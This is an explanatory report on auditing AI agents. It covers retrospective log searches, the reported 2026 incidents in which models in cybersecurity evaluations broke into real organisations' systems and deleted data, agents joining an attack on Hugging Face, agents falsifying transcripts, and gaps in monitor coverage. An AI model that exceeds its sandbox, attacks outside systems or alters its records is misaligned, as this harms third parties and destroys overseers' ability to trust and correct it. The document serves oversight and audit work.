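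Few people know both AI and auditing. Schuett suggests that companies train auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing, and Gomez and colleagues write that internal audit teams often lack the digital skills for continuous audits. Surveys do little to measure this gap. In late 2025 the IIA and the audit software company AuditBoard surveyed 373 senior internal audit leaders in North America about fraud that uses AI, not about testing a company's own agents. The IIA's *Internal Audit Upskilling for Critical AI Capabilities* includes courses on writing prompts and on using AI to coordinate audit work, but an auditor could complete both without learning how to examine an agent.

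The shortage may matter less for companies that use AI than for those that develop it. The refund audit required access to records, some arithmetic and a colleague who knew the refund rules, but nobody needed to understand how the model worked. If the retailer had bought the agent, though, the auditor might not know about faults that the supplier had already found. Reed and colleagues note that such knowledge often stays with the companies that built or adapted a system, sometimes because they consider it confidential. A buyer can ask for it in the contract, but a small retailer may not have the bargaining power to get it.

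Reed and colleagues also argue that reviewing events afterward becomes ineffective for managing risk when AI systems act autonomously. They are writing about regulators, but an annual audit has the same weakness, because an agent can do all its damage between audits. Auditors can still test in advance whether the controls meant to limit that damage work. No audit could have stopped Knight Capital's losses once trading began, but an auditor who had tested the account's $2 million limit a year earlier would have found that it did not stop anything.

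## Searching past logs and admitting outside assessors

An internal audit shows whether an agent's controls work now. When a firm discovers a fault, it also needs to find out what else went wrong while nobody was checking, and it can often do so by searching its stored records. Anthropic found several serious incidents this way in 2026, months after they happened, and then agreed to let outsiders examine the same records.

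### How a retrospective log review works

The wholesaler's finance director learns of the fuel surcharge on 2 November. By then, the invoice agent has made about 80,000 payments since its owner left in March. Software cannot search for "mistakes", so the director first has to define them, and she chooses payments that no current contract or price list supports. She then chooses to search the bank statements rather than the agent's own log, which might be missing some payments.

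Software compares each payment with the contracts in force that day and flags 1,200. A bookkeeper spends two minutes reading each one, 40 hours in total, and finds 880 surcharges and 40 other wrong payments.

To estimate what the software missed, he checks a random 300 of the 78,800 payments it passed. Three are wrong, which suggests about 790 more errors, but the sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from 270 to 2,300. He looks for what the three have in common, adjusts the search and runs it again. The wholesaler then asks the haulier for a refund and tells any suppliers it has underpaid.

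Random samples are little help when only a handful of records in a huge archive matter. A firm can instead plant records that show the behaviour and count how many the search finds. If the search finds 95 out of 100, its true catch rate is probably between 89% and 98%, provided real cases look like the planted ones.

The records can also be wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the Hugging Face attack, reports that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Reviewers therefore need some records that the agent cannot alter, like the wholesaler's bank statements.

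### Anthropic's search in July 2026

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the search, which covered 141,006 evaluation runs. In these evaluations, a model tries to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

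Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the first day of the search. By the next day it had identified six runs, in three incidents, in which models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest dated from April. In four of the runs, the model attacked the same organisation and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In a later assessment, Anthropic added that the model in this incident had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another incident, a model's actions affected 15 outside systems.

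All three incidents happened in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cybersecurity skills. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access. They did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew.

On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations. By the time it published its findings on 30 July, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic was much quicker to tell those affected than OpenAI was in the Medicare case, where 29 days passed between the discovery and the first email. But Anthropic took about three months to detect the April incident, while OpenAI took 54 days to detect the Medicare one.

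In August, while gathering transcripts that METR had requested, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. These came from runs that also turned out to have had internet access. Anthropic says they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone undetected for at least six months.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for simple signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those in a second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

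Finding all four known cases is reassuring, but four cases make a small test. The search's catch rate could be anywhere from 51% to 100%, according to the formula used earlier for planted errors, and the test was easier if Anthropic designed the search with those four cases in mind. Reading a random sample of the other 472 million transcripts would not resolve this uncertainty, because even if 3,000 sampled transcripts were clean, the rest could still contain hundreds of thousands of incidents.

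Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that their targets were part of a simulation. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also said it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. Anthropic says it made this error partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, but it could have published the facts just as quickly and left the explanation open.

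### Why nobody had looked

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests why the company hadn't run the first search sooner. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The effort involved is a less likely reason, because the search took a day.

Such a sample could easily have missed the incidents. If Anthropic had reviewed a random tenth of the 141,006 runs, it would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six runs involved in the incidents, and about a one in 300 chance of including a run from each of the three incidents.

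Anthropic searched only after its rival OpenAI disclosed an accident, and the reason is less clear. The disclosure may have shown Anthropic what to look for, but Anthropic already intended these tests to have no internet access, so it could have checked for outside connections before then. It acknowledges that it and Irregular could have verified the environments beforehand, monitored the runs live and reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

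Incentives could also have delayed the search. Searching past logs takes few resources, but finding something can bring lawsuits, bad publicity and a pause in testing, while a company that doesn't search has nothing to disclose. Once a competitor has admitted to an incident, a similar admission is less embarrassing, and a company that still hasn't looked may have to explain why. Nothing published shows that Anthropic reasoned this way. It started searching within two days of OpenAI's disclosure and published a week later, which fits inattention better than concealment.

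On 29 July, two days after Anthropic contacted Irregular, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website from a misconfigured test. OpenAI (2026) does not say whether Anthropic's discovery led to this one. METR also searched its own evaluations and reported on 31 August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders (METR, 2026).

According to the same OpenAI statement, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, detected a problem much faster. On 25 July, it began an evaluation in which models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the limits of the test. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual activity on 28 July, and staff contained it within about an hour. They had deliberately given the models internet access, so they may have been watching more closely than people who believed that a test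 was sealed.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, nine days apart, do not establish an industry pattern. There could still be one, because a company that has not searched its records has nothing to report. Companies could search routinely instead of waiting for news of an incident elsewhere. A company that searched all new records once a month would find a detectable fault about 15 days after it occurred, on average. Whenever another company published an incident, it could also check whether its own records would reveal a similar one.

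### Anthropic's changes

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Software now monitors evaluations as they run. If a model tries to leave its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Each run in the four incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person alerted in the first hour could have prevented much of what followed.

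The company asked outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, to check that the task is solvable, and to monitor the run live. It also asked them to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access may be false.

Anthropic then tested whether its new monitors would have caught the first three incidents. The live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another type, which reviews a model's reasoning after the run, missed one incident because it treated the targets as simulated based on that reasoning. As with OpenAI's estimate for its own monitors, these tests used the incidents that had prompted the changes.

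People can also make a good screen less effective by dismissing its warnings. Anthropic found that staff had sometimes mistaken correct warnings about faulty training tasks for false alarms, which left those tasks in use for longer. The company could measure how often this happens by having a second person reread a random sample of dismissed warnings.

Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an outside investigation of all four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first, and the two sides can extend it.

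### Assessors inside the company

METR carried out the first embedded assessment at a leading AI developer in March 2026, when one of its employees spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. The employee found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. METR (2026) says Anthropic received a 26-page report, and only some METR staff received a copy, which was redacted. METR published more detailed findings in May.

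The second assessment followed the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days in July and August. They studied how the agents had behaved, mostly between 7 and 13 July, and concluded that about 1,200 had used the improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their scope excluded the events of May, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs.

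OpenAI gave the outside assessors more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, all extremely long. Three people reading on site for six eight-hour days would have had less than seven minutes for each transcript. The assessors relied heavily on AI agents to do the reading, and METR describes those agents as often unreliable. The assessors also could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

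OpenAI first invited the outside assessors for two days. It asked them back after they raised questions about how it had assembled the data, and again after they reported that the data were incomplete. The extra access strengthened their conclusions but depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

### A proposal for continuous access

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) set out how such arrangements should work in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They argue that many risks depend on how a developer uses and supervises AI internally, which an outsider cannot judge by testing a finished model over the internet. An assessor inside the company can follow up an unexpected finding by asking the engineer responsible. An investigation after an accident can also start sooner, because the company and the assessor have already agreed the terms.

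Under the proposal, evaluators would examine at least how a company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models behave as intended. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing any request.

They prefer continuous assessment to occasional visits because models and controls change quickly. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. A senior employee would be formally accountable for the company's response to each finding, and evaluators would take serious unresolved concerns to the board. The company would then publish which recommendations it planned to adopt.

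Charnock and colleagues also point out that developers do not disclose what share of their internal agents' activity they monitor. Anthropic says its monitoring now covers "most" other internal use of its most advanced agents. OpenAI was similarly vague about its coverage before the Hugging Face attack, and its monitoring at the time excluded the evaluations that led to the breach.

The share of activity that monitors cover matters as much as their quality. Suppose they flag 90% of harmful actions in the activity they cover, but cover only 60% of all activity. If harmful actions are spread evenly, the monitors flag 54% of them. Better monitors that flag 95% would raise this to only 57%, while extending the original ones to all activity would raise it to 90%. An embedded evaluator could estimate coverage by comparing the number of actions the monitors received with the total in the company's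 usage records.

The proposal rests on two short pilots and on the example of industries such as banking and nuclear power, where inspectors already work on site. Nobody has yet compared embedded and remote assessments of the same company to see which finds more.

### Cost, secrecy and independence

At the $20,000 per person-month assumed earlier, a permanent team of six evaluators costs $1.44 million a year. If a serious breach costs $20 million, the team pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of one by about seven percentage points. This estimate leaves out the time company staff spend helping the evaluators, and computing costs, which can be large. METR used roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models in its short investigation there. The estimate also leaves out losses to outsiders. Counting them would mean that a smaller reduction in risk could justify the team.

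METR takes no payment for these assessments. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, it relies on donations, though AI companies give it access and usage credits. Its evaluators don't risk losing a fee over a harsh report, but they could lose access. In its report on OpenAI, METR acknowledges that the need for good relations with companies and the fear of discouraging others from inviting investigators affected judgment calls in drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

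Confidentiality has so far limited what the public can see more than what evaluators can see. A company has good reason to hide customer data or details that would help a thief, but if it can remove such material, it can also remove embarrassing evidence. The confidentiality terms varied widely over a few months.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written by three METR employees, assesses part of Anthropic's August report based on that report alone. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication but asked for only minor changes. METR also saw internal data and interviewed staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI speeds up the company's research.

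| METR's work | What METR could see | What the company could keep from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, July and August | Messages and transcripts that OpenAI supplied | Any non-public information |
| Review of Anthropic's August risk report | The internal report only | Any part, or the whole review |
| Speed of Anthropic's research, August to October | Internal data and staff interviews | Any non-public information |
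| Continuing access at Anthropic, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Limited categories, such as customer data |

METR spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic's research and submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove material, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic also refused a few of METR's data requests. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on hidden evidence.

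Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. He said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as calling this a trade-off the company is still considering. His reason is plausible, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can judge whether it justifies each removal. A second evaluator with the same access could make that judgment without publishing the evidence.

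There is some evidence that METR's evaluators can publicly disagree with their host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds.

### Pledges, laws and progress by December 2026

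In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators whether or not other companies did. Altman then promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). However, a company could meet that pledge while giving them far less access than METR has at Anthropic.

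Anthropic began carrying out its promise on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish without Anthropic's approval. If Anthropic removes something, METR can describe the kind of material removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

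Only METR had this level of access at first. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower levels. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can also publish freely, while those at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. According to the same report, OpenAI had promised a similar arrangement but had not yet put it in place.

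By early November METR had published its assessment of Anthropic's research and its two reviews of the August risk report. All three began before the new arrangement, so they are poor evidence of how well the October terms work. The findings of METR's separate investigation of the four hacking incidents do not appear to have been public by the start of December.

The Illinois law SB 315 requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with these requirements. The auditor could establish whether a company follows its framework without testing any monitors, so the audit's value depends on what the company commits to in its framework. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have qualified independent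 evaluators test their models, but these tests do not show how a company supervises the agents it runs.

California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, provides for a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditor misconduct. The register could help a company or regulator avoid an auditor with a bad record, but it would not give any auditor the right to enter a company or see its logs.
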